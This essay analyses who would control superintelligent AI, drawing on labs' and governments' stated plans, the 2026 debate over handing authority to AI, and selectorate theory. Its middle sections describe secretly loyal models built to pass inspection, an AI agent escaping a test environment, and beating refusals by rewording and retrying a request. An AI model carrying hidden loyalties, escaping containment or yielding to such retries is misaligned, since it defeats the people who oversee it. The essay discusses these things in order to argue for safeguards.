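In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says he prefers a future in which people hold power "in a decentralized way" to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and that he wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions. Euronews (2026) reports that he wrote on his blog the same month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring".

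Giving everyone access to a model does not determine who trains its values or who can afford to run a million copies of it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should decide the limits on AI democratically, and admitted that the company did not yet know how to arrange this. OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with methods. In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman left it to society to decide how far AI should surpass people, but again proposed no way of deciding.

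Altman has been more concrete in private. In October 2026 he described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might enforce safety rules on every lab. The labs might merge or pool their work in something like CERN. Or one developer might use self-improving AI to grow so rich that it could "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning it could cut competitors off from chips.

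Altman favored an international body modeled on the IAEA and called dominance by one company "terrible", but he said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). A Chinese account, 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, adds that he expected OpenAI to decide within a year which outcome to work for. Neither report covers the hardest case, in which OpenAI is the company far ahead and no international body exists.

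Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given the fullest account of what should happen to rivals. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped the democracies' lead would last, in an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union broke up.

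In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei was more worried about the winners. He thought democracies should use AI for defense but never for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. He also listed AI companies among those who might seize power, and admitted this was awkward for the head of one to say. He suggested companies could promise not to stockpile weapons and not to let one person use huge amounts of computing power without oversight.

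One critic, CA23 (2026), infers in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has a less public plan. Based on the company's behavior, CA23 thinks it intends to build the most capable AI it can control, spend its lead on safety research, and then "gamble on a pivotal act", a single step that would prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI. This is much like the outcome Altman called terrible. CA23 also doubts that Anthropic's lead would last even a month.

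In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg promised to give everyone "personal superintelligence" so that they can pursue what they value. He said unnamed competitors want instead to direct superintelligence centrally and have people live on a share of its output. But Meta would still train the AI, and he did not discuss what Meta would do if its AI were better than anyone else's.

Elon Musk says xAI's aim is to understand the universe, and he has argued that a curious AI would want to keep humanity around. He has been less consistent about control. In October 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he did not want to build a "robot army" unless he had strong influence over it. The next month he said that AI, not people, would be in charge in the long run.

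DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has made the most complete proposal for who should decide how to use AGI. In early 2025 he called for a joint international project to develop it, inspectors to watch for unsafe work elsewhere, and a body of many countries to make those decisions.

| | Who benefits | Who decides | What happens to rivals | Does the winner give power back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Americans, then allies who buy American AI | Washington and American companies | Adversaries lose access to the best chips | No, it aims to keep its lead |
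| Chinese government | All countries, especially poorer ones | Each government at home, with the UN coordinating | They join a common body | Not stated |
| OpenAI | All of humanity | "Democratic processes", by a method not yet chosen | In 2018, OpenAI helps a safer rival that is about to succeed. In 2026, all labs accept shared limits | Not stated |
| Amodei | Democracies, then countries that accept their terms | Elected governments, within limits | Autocracies fall behind until they accept a deal | Not stated, though in 2024 he hoped the democracies' lead would last |
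| Zuckerberg | Individual users | Individual users | Not stated | Not stated |
| Musk | Humanity | Musk wants strong influence at first, and expects AI to be in charge later | Not stated | Not to people, if his prediction is right |
| Hassabis | Everyone | A body of many countries | They join the project or face inspections | The project would share power from the start |

Nobody in the table names a date or a condition for giving up a decisive advantage. Hassabis would avoid the problem by sharing power before anyone has such an advantage, but he could not carry out this plan alone, because Google refused to let DeepMind leave and Alphabet's founders hold most of the votes.

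### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should stay in control at all. If people gave an AI authority they could not take back, none of the human candidates would control it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, helped start the argument with a lecture at Harvard in October. He said the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take over the direction of society. People in the industry did not necessarily think this was good, he said, but they shared "the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a big lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone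 dying.

In the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published on November 25, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions who said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. The argument is that once AI is clearly better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, more people die if humans refuse to hand over control. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

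Two rivals had already spoken out against handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Altman had said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all future "agency and control" was a "terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

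Amodei answered within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called giving AI the power to govern "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), but he had mixed views on letting it do jobs such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, because it could save many lives but also destroy jobs quickly. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). In his view, they repeated slogans about human control while building the same kind of products.

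Axios stood by its report. But in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) observes that Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are much alike. The Axios report also describes what some employees believe, which is compatible with Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders still make it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover.

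Amodei's critics can cite some of his earlier remarks about handing decisions to AI. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In the 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on their own judgment of what to reward, perhaps using values derived from people's. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if AI would make better decisions.

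The distinction between governing and doing a job holds for a single car or drug, but it weakens as AI takes on more jobs. According to Anthropic's share filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei accepts that AI may need limits on building its own successors, but has not said where to set them. People could keep every formal power and still be unable to check the AI's work, much as Pakistan's prime minister chairs the nuclear authority but depends on the army for information. A better test is whether people can still understand a decision, reverse it and manage without the AI if they have to.

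None of Amodei's rivals has solved this problem either. Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know a handover is a bad and unpopular plan but have no other plan if they build superintelligence.

### How much the words are worth

A promise is informative only if people with bad intentions are less likely to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all leaders would share power after winning and half would keep it for themselves. If 95 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second promise to share, hearing the promise raises the chance that a leader would share power from 50 to 51 percent. Now suppose 40 percent of the first group but only 5 percent of the second would give outsiders a veto that the leader cannot cancel. Seeing a leader do this raises the chance from 50 to 89 percent.

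Most of the promises in the table commit the candidates to almost nothing. The same is true of the strongest sentence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on November 30, 2026. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than have people lose control of their future because of it. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI can be relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

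In the same post, OpenAI also says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. Anthropic gave up military business rather than drop its two limits, and later delayed a training run. In September Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and both companies have since let evaluators in. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

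These actions are better evidence than essays, but the companies acted while competitors were close behind and governments could still punish them. The actions show that a company will make some sacrifices for safety, but they show much less about whether it would give up power that nobody could take from it.

Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight than promises. Amodei had little to gain by naming AI companies as a danger. The US government's open talk of dominance is also believable because it alienates allies the United States needs, although it may win votes at home.

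It also matters whether the speaker will still be in charge. Trump cannot bind the next president, and Altman's board could replace him.

### Two promises tested

OpenAI's Charter pledges to help a safer rival and says that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival had reached that point and was careful enough to deserve help. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this pledge and the cap on investors' returns as evidence that the company's incentives were good.

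OpenAI's profit cap would have mattered most if the company had pulled far ahead and earned enormous profits, but OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

The pledge to help a rival is still on OpenAI's website, but Altman left it out of the principles he published in April 2026. He wrote only that OpenAI might sometimes need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on safety before going further. He also promised to be transparent about how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain the omission. By December, Anthropic's best public model ranked above OpenAI's. OpenAI had not announced that any rival met the pledge's conditions, and Altman had instead told his staff that the company could not lose ground.

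OpenAI has not clearly broken its pledge, because the conditions are so vague. There is also a respectable reason to drop it. If every careful lab joined the leader, one project would control the most advanced AI, which is the concentration of power that the Charter warns against. But Altman has not given that reason, and the pledge faded just as keeping it might have started to require a sacrifice from OpenAI.

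**America promised to keep advanced chips from its adversaries.** The 2025 plan treated this as a matter of national security. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was far better than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there, though it was not the company's best. Supporters argued that such sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. In November 2026, the government tightened its policy again with the rule on overseas data centers.

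Less than five months after publishing the plan, the administration was willing to relax one of its main restrictions for a price. Its stated aim of dominance may be sincere, but a rival could better predict American policy from the chip licenses than from the plan.

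## How few people would direct the AI inside each institution

A leader usually needs other people's help to break a promise. A president who wants to jail opponents needs police officers, prosecutors, jailers and clerks, and any of them can refuse, talk to a reporter or resign. This informal check on power has sometimes worked when the official checks were failing.

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within ten months. In August 1991 officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the hard-liners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup collapsed after three days.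 OpenAI's employees reversed Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave.

The fewer people a leader needs to carry out an illegal plan, the lower the risk that someone will refuse or leak it. Suppose each person who learns of the plan has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of doing so, whatever the others do. If the plan needs 100 people, the chance that at least one refuses or leaks it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. With ten people it is 18 percent, and with three it is 6 percent. Real people influence one another, so one public refusal can encourage others, and fear can silence a whole department, but the risk is still lower with fewer people.

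AI that did the helpers' work would reduce the number of people needed. A million copies of one model also provide much less protection than a million people, because the copies all had the same training. If one copy would carry out an order, the rest probably would too.

### How AI could replace the helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They conclude that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. They identify three risk factors.

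An army or a government might openly adopt AI that obeys the person at the top. This would sound reasonable, since a president is the lawful commander of the armed forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, designers train military AI to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority. In another, a lab's managers reject ethical limits on the AI that does its engineering because they would slow the work. The AI then follows any legal instruction, including one that helps someone take power later.

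**Hidden loyalties.** A chief executive could have a lab's AI researchers make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. An army that later bought the lab's AI could miss the loyalty, because the system would have been built to pass inspection. Researchers have already trained demonstration models that conceal their aims. For now, doing this to a major model would take a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice, but those obstacles disappear once AI does the work.

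**Exclusive access.** Today many of a lab's employees can use its newest model, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. Labs will probably limit access further as models become more dangerous, but executives and senior officials could exempt themselves. If AI also replaced the human researchers, hardly anyone else would need access. The few who had it could get better strategic advice than any opponent could, and hide how capable the system was.

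Each of these makes the others easier. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plant loyalties that nobody else's AI could find. Forethought adds that a coup would not require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops did not intervene.

### Would anyone notice in time?

AI could also make oversight much better. Human inspectors can read only a sample of a lab's records, while AI could read all of them. Forethought also accepts that tools for finding hidden loyalties will improve. How well oversight works would depend on whether the inspectors' AI is as good as the lab's and whether the inspectors can see the training data. An inspector using a model six months out of date would be at a serious disadvantage during a fast takeoff. Inspectors should also avoid relying on the model they are inspecting, or on another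 from the same lab, because either could have the hidden loyalty they are looking for.

Rivals, courts and legislatures might also react before the change was complete. Replacing soldiers and civil servants would take years of budgets and purchases, and many of the people losing their jobs would object loudly. This is a good reason to doubt that a president could openly build a personally loyal army in peacetime, though there would be less scrutiny in a war or a pandemic. These obstacles would do less to prevent hidden loyalties and exclusive access, because both could begin inside one company without a purchase or a vote. Competitors would provide some protection as long as they stayed within a few months of the leading company.

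Forethought's argument also depends on AI far beyond today's. A leader who wanted to do without people would need software and also robots that could guard buildings and repair power lines. If those robots take decades to develop, human helpers will keep much of their power, and institutions will have time to adapt.

### Counting the people with formal power

If AI did take over the helpers' work, the main obstacles left inside an institution would be the people with a legal right to stop an order, and some institutions have very few of them.

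At Anthropic, the founders' special share decides any general vote. A majority of the seven founders, meaning at least four people, directs that share, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report on an early copy of the share filing.

Founders lose their say if they quit, die or sell too many shares, and the other founders may remove one for cause. Popular AI explains that the rule requires a majority of the remaining founders, so the number needed can fall. Three would be enough if five founders remained, and two if only three remained.

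But the founders' share does not control the board. The three directors it elects would need the support of at least one of the four directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. Anthropic states in the filing that the trust can also remove the directors it elects. If the trustees decide by majority, three of the current four could replace most of the board.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic day to day, so he can direct the AI until four directors stop him. Not all of the directors are independent of him. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put his sister Daniela, the company's president, on its nominations and corporate governance committee.

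The table applies the same method to the other candidates. It counts the people who could give an order without anyone else's consent and the people who could lawfully stop that order. For the consortium, it uses Forethought's proposal based on Intelsat and counts each government as one person, its leader.

| Candidate | Fewest people who could direct the AI | Fewest people who could lawfully stop them |
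|---|---|---|
| US government | 1, the president | 1 federal judge temporarily, or 5 Supreme Court justices, if someone can sue. 218 members of the House could refuse to fund the program |
| US military command | 1, the commander, within the president's orders | 1, the president or the defense secretary |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1, Xi Jinping | On paper, 4 of the 7 members of the Standing Committee, except on military orders |
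| OpenAI | 1, the chief executive | A majority of the company's directors. For releases, a majority of the Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | 1, the chief executive | 4 of the 7 directors |
| SpaceX | 1, Musk | Nobody inside the company |
| Meta | 1, Zuckerberg | Nobody inside the company for long |
| Alphabet | 1, the chief executive | 2, Page and Brin, by replacing the board |
| The Pentagon, using a company's model | 1, the president | As for the US government. The company's chief executive could also withhold the next version |
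| Consortium | 1, the US president, for ordinary decisions. At least 6 leaders for major ones | For major decisions, 1, the US president, or any 4 of the other 8 founding members |

In every row, one person could give at least the ordinary orders, so the candidates differ mainly in who could stop that person. Even when the same number of people could do so, the risks to them can differ greatly. Four Anthropic directors who outvoted Amodei would risk a brief conflict with him, while four members of the Standing Committee who outvoted Xi might risk prison.

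Everyone in the last column also has to learn of the order before they can act, and they have often depended on helpers to reveal it. Opponents of the NSA's phone-records program could not challenge it effectively until Snowden leaked the court order behind it. Replacing human staff with AI would therefore weaken judges, legislators and directors as well, even if their legal powers stayed the same.

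### Models trained to refuse

The people who carry out leaders' orders have often been a poor check on abuse. American soldiers killed villagers at My Lai, and officials in Xinjiang sent thousands of people to camps after software flagged them. An AI that reliably refused such orders could be a better check than a frightened conscript, because nobody can threaten its family.

Anthropic tries to train this into Claude with a document it calls a constitution. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's next sentence: "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

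OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the top-level rules, called root, override any message from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, or users. When two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes". That promise covers OpenAI's own conduct, whereas Anthropic's rule tells the model to refuse Anthropic.

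The difference is partly deliberate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that the company does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a huge number of people.

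OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because "illegitimate" can be hard to define. Suppose a president postpones an election after an earthquake, a court approves, and the legislature calls it a coup. An AI asked to help would be taking a side whether it agreed or refused. But some cases are clear, such as forging election results, and a model can refuse to help with those without settling every constitutional dispute. On paper, Anthropic's rule is better for preventing the lab's own leaders from seizing power.

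It could also bring Anthropic into conflict with the government again if a president called an operation lawful but the model judged it an illegitimate seizure of power.

Another weakness of AI refusals is that a new copy of a model may have no record of earlier requests, whereas a person who turns down an illegal order remembers it and can warn others. If a model refuses 99 times out of 100 and each attempt is independent, someone who rewords the request and tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one copy to help.

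### Who can rewrite the rules

The companies that wrote these rules can also change them. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. This makes it harder for one executive to rewrite the rules quietly, but everyone in the group works for the company. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's constitution leaves open who must approve changes to it. He thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since Anthropic will need to correct it as it learns more.

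Outsiders have little power to hold Anthropic to Claude's constitution. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for training the model, not as a binding statement of the company's beliefs or a source of legal liability. A Lawfare article asks where the authority to issue a constitution comes from. Anthropic can revise Claude's constitution by itself, without the kind of agreement between Congress and the states that makes the US Constitution hard to change.

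Publishing the rules helps because outsiders can notice when the text changes. But a lab could train a private model differently without changing the public text. Forethought notes that employees already have access to "helpful-only" models with few safety limits. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can go wrong. An outsider who caught a model breaking a rule might therefore not be able to tell a mistake from a deliberate change.

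So the rules currently protect better against a customer or a rogue officer than against the lab's leadership. They restrain the leaders mainly because employees would have to retrain the model, and some might object. Having AI do the AI research would remove that human check.

### Logs, shared approval and access for several parties

Logging would partly make up for the loss of human witnesses. A lab or an army could record every instruction to its most capable AI and every change to the AI's training, and send copies to people its leader cannot dismiss. Inspectors could then see that someone had made the same forbidden request 100 times. They would need AI, preferably from a different developer, to search so many records. They would also need the power to act on what they found.

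Shared approval would raise the number of people needed to direct the AI. For example, a system could require three of five people to approve any change to whose orders a model follows. If the chief executive appointed all five, one person might still control the outcome. The rule would be a stronger check if the board, a court and a legislature each chose some of them. Forethought also recommends security strong enough to keep a lab's own senior executives from accessing models that lack safeguards, which a written policy alone cannot do.

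If several parties had access to the strongest AI, no single group would be the only one with good advice. Forethought recommends that labs share their capabilities with several independent bodies, that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A congressional committee with access to the model the president uses could test the administration's claims about that model. But wider access creates more opportunities for theft and misuse, so it would be safer to let the committee use the model on a secure server than to give the committee the weights.

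Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power, though removing some would require other people's consent. Leaders have a reason to accept the safeguards now, because none of them knows who will end up with the strongest AI and each would want protection from the others. Any leader who pulls far ahead will have less reason to accept them. The safeguards therefore need to be in place before that happens, while labs still depend on engineers who could refuse to remove them.

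## Does past conduct predict conduct with AI? Selectorate theory and its critics

From 1885 to 1908 King Leopold II was both Belgium's constitutional monarch and the personal owner of the Congo Free State, a central African territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium. At home he supported public works to relieve unemployment and an 1889 law that kept children under twelve out of work. In the Congo his agents forced people to collect rubber, and they beat, maimed or killed those who missed their quotas. Some estimates put the deaths as high as ten million, though nobody had counted the population beforehand and historians dispute the figure.

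By 1885 Leopold had been king of Belgium for twenty years, and his record there would have led most people to expect a decent ruler of the Congo. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) treats the two countries as a natural experiment, because the same man ruled both at once but needed the support of different people in each. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament and with ministers who depended on voters, while in the Congo he needed only the men he hired, above all the Force Publique, a private army whose low pay he topped up with commissions on the rubber it delivered.

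If this explanation is right, a government or company that has behaved well may have done so mostly because of the people it had to satisfy, and powerful AI could change who those people are.

### Why leaders spend money on the public

The explanation comes from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both are large in a democracy and small in a military junta. A dictator who holds rigged elections has a large selectorate but a small coalition. The Harvard Growth Lab talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* applies the same scheme to corporations,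 where the shareholders are the selectorate.

A leader can reward supporters privately, with bribes or contracts, or provide public goods such as roads and fair courts, which benefit everyone. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. A leader who needs ten supporters can give them $100 each, and they will prefer the cash. If the leader needs a hundred, each gets only $10, so they will prefer the public good.

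Real leaders mix the two. Suppose a leader has a budget of 100, spends *x* on public goods and divides the rest equally among W supporters. Each supporter values the result at

(100 − *x*)/W + √*x*

Because of the square root, each extra unit of public spending does less good than the one before. An extra unit reduces each supporter's private rewards by 1/W and brings each a benefit of 1/(2√*x*). The loss and the benefit are equal when √*x* = W/2, so the best *x* for the supporters is W²/4, up to the limit of 100.

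| Supporters needed (W) | Spent on public goods | Private reward for each supporter | Total value to a supporter | Value to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A leader who needs twenty supporters spends everything on public goods, whether or not he cares about the public. The supporters are best off in the smallest coalition, so they have a reason to keep others out.

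### Why supporters stay loyal

The table assumes that the leader spends the whole budget on staying popular. Often he can keep some of it, because his supporters are afraid to switch sides. A rival may promise them anything, but once in power he can choose other supporters. If he chooses at random, a supporter who defects has only a W/S chance of a place in his coalition.

Suppose the leader needs ten supporters and any successor would spend the budget as the table shows. If the selectorate has 20 members, a defector has an even chance of a place. He can expect 5 from public goods and half of 7.5 in private rewards, or 8.75 in all. The leader only has to match this, so he can halve each supporter's private reward and keep 37.5 for himself. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, the chance falls to one in a hundred. The leader can then cut the private reward to 0.075 and keep 74.25. (This ignores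 any one-time bribe that the rival might pay for switching.)

A dictator benefits from giving millions of people a meaningless vote because it makes each of his real supporters easier to replace. A leader who needs twenty supporters doesn't gain this advantage, because those supporters receive no private rewards they could lose by defecting.

The theory predicts that dictators can govern badly and still survive. They stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, according to the Independent Institute's review of the 2003 book. But Bueno de Mesquita says they are more likely than democrats to fall in their first two years, before their supporters trust them to deliver. Until then, they have a reason to imitate democrats, so a leader's early record can be very misleading about how the leader will govern once secure.

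### If AI replaces the supporters

The theory's premise is that no leader can rule alone. If loyal AI took over the work of soldiers and officials, W would fall. In the example, reducing W from 20 to 2 cuts public spending from 100 to 1, even though the leader's character has not changed.

Some cruelty might end too. The Force Publique was brutal partly because Leopold paid it by results. Its men killed villagers and turned in the severed hands as proof that they had been fighting rebels. Leopold also needed the villagers' labor, since nobody else could gather the rubber. A controller with AI and robots would not have to enrich violent henchmen, force anyone to work, or persecute a minority because his supporters wanted its land.

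The theory makes no prediction when W is very near 0. The controller does not have to buy anyone's support, so he keeps the whole budget and spends it as he likes. Selectorate theorists usually treat a leader's own wishes as a minor matter that affects only the money left after he has paid his supporters, but those wishes would decide almost everything if the controller needed nobody.

Bueno de Mesquita gives examples of what autocrats have done with such freedom. He thinks Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China were civic-minded. Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro seem to have wanted to help the poor, but their policies did great harm. He thinks most others looted the state. Good advice from AI might keep some well-meant policies from ending in disaster, if the controller listened to it, but it would not make a selfish controller generous.

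W would probably not fall to zero at first. A controller might still need a few engineers who could retrain the AI, or the generals of an allied country. The theory's prediction is most discouraging for this stage, because a handful of essential people could demand enormous rewards at everyone else's expense.

### The intelligence curse

Selectorate theory is mainly about who can remove a leader, while *The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is about who makes the leader rich. A government that lives on taxes from its people's work has a reason to educate them and give them reliable courts, because they will then earn more. That incentive is much weaker when the government lives on oil. Countries with abundant natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

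If AI and robots did nearly all the work, governments would get their revenue from AI companies, which would not need employees. Drago and Laine expect this resource curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil states still need people to run their wells, armies and offices, and because oil runs out, they have a reason to develop other industries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that states serve human needs because they depend on people's participation.

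Research on selectorates supports part of this. A leader who fears a revolution can win people over with public goods, or suppress the freedoms that would help them organize. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that the choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. Leaders with large natural resource revenues are especially likely to respond to a threat by shrinking their coalition.

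But oil states vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar resource revenue per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000, and one autocrat ruled each for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

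Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and defeat an uprising with drones. They are more hopeful about Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, so voters could insist on sharing the money. Because citizens' claim to that money rests on their votes rather than their labor, it could in principle survive automation. But votes matter only if soldiers and officials would refuse to serve a government that ignored voters, and AI might replace those people, which oil never did.

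Policy can help if it comes early, and *Position* (2026) recommends taxing the use of AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But such a tax would itself make governments depend on revenue from AI. Citizens would also need a secure legal claim to the money.

A more optimistic reply is that AI might make the world so rich that even a slightly benevolent controller would keep everyone comfortable, since doing so would take only a tiny fraction of his wealth. Drago and Laine answer that greed has no natural limit and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power. In the worked example, the best amount of public spending depends on W but not on the size of the budget. A leader who needs two supporters would spend 1 on public goods even if he had 10,000. Any spending beyond that would be voluntary, so he could stop it.

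### How good is the evidence?

Leopold's case supports selectorate theory less clearly than it first seems to. When he became king, only 137,000 of Belgium's nearly six million people could vote, so most of the workers his reforms helped were outside the selectorate. The strikes and riots of 1886 probably explain the public works and labor laws at least as well as elections do.

Racism is another possible explanation for Leopold's conduct in the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita tests it by looking at Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, but like Leopold he depended on a small coalition, and he stole from the state and had his opponents tortured and killed. His case shows that such a regime doesn't require a racist ruler, but racism may still have mattered under Leopold, who by Bueno de Mesquita's own figures was responsible for roughly ten or more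 times as many deaths as Mobutu.

The four theorists' main evidence came from comparing many countries. They rated the size of each country's coalition on a scale of only five values and the size of its selectorate on a scale of three, then checked whether larger coalitions went with more public goods. They reported that people under the largest coalitions lived almost 13.5 years longer than people under the smallest, and that the largest coalitions cut illiteracy by 20 to 40 percent.

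Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so a free press or democratic habits might explain these results instead. The theorists tried to rule this out, but *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that their method did not work. The theorists had removed the part of each country's democracy score that their coalition and selectorate ratings could predict, and controlled only for the rest. This gave the coalition credit for everything it had in common with democracy, exactly as if they had not controlled for democracy at all.

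Clarke and Stone recalculated 70 of the results with the full scores. In 28 of them the effect of coalition size was no longer statistically significant, and in another five it was significant in the opposite direction. The estimate for life expectancy had been more than four times too large.

Replying in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests that did not use it. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of the 31 it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later built a measure from V-Dem's data. This measure generally accounted for 30 policy outcomes better than eight common measures of regime type did, even among dictatorships alone. These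 results come from the theory's own inventors, but they answer the most damaging objection.

Gallagher and Hanson (2015) argue in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* that many autocracies have no formal rules for replacing the leader, or have rules that nobody follows, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the winning coalition. They also think that flawed measurements undermine the theory's claims about how long rulers survive, and they call the theory a "blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. Their criticism matters for AI because a controller backed by loyal machines would be this kind of autocrat, and we could only guess how many essential supporters he had.

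Leaders do seem to govern better when they answer to many people, but it is much less certain that the number of essential supporters is the reason. If it is, good government could disappear soon after AI replaced those supporters. If democracy also works because leaders and officials believe that leaders who lose elections should leave office, some good conduct might last longer, at least until people without those beliefs took over.

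### When individual leaders matter

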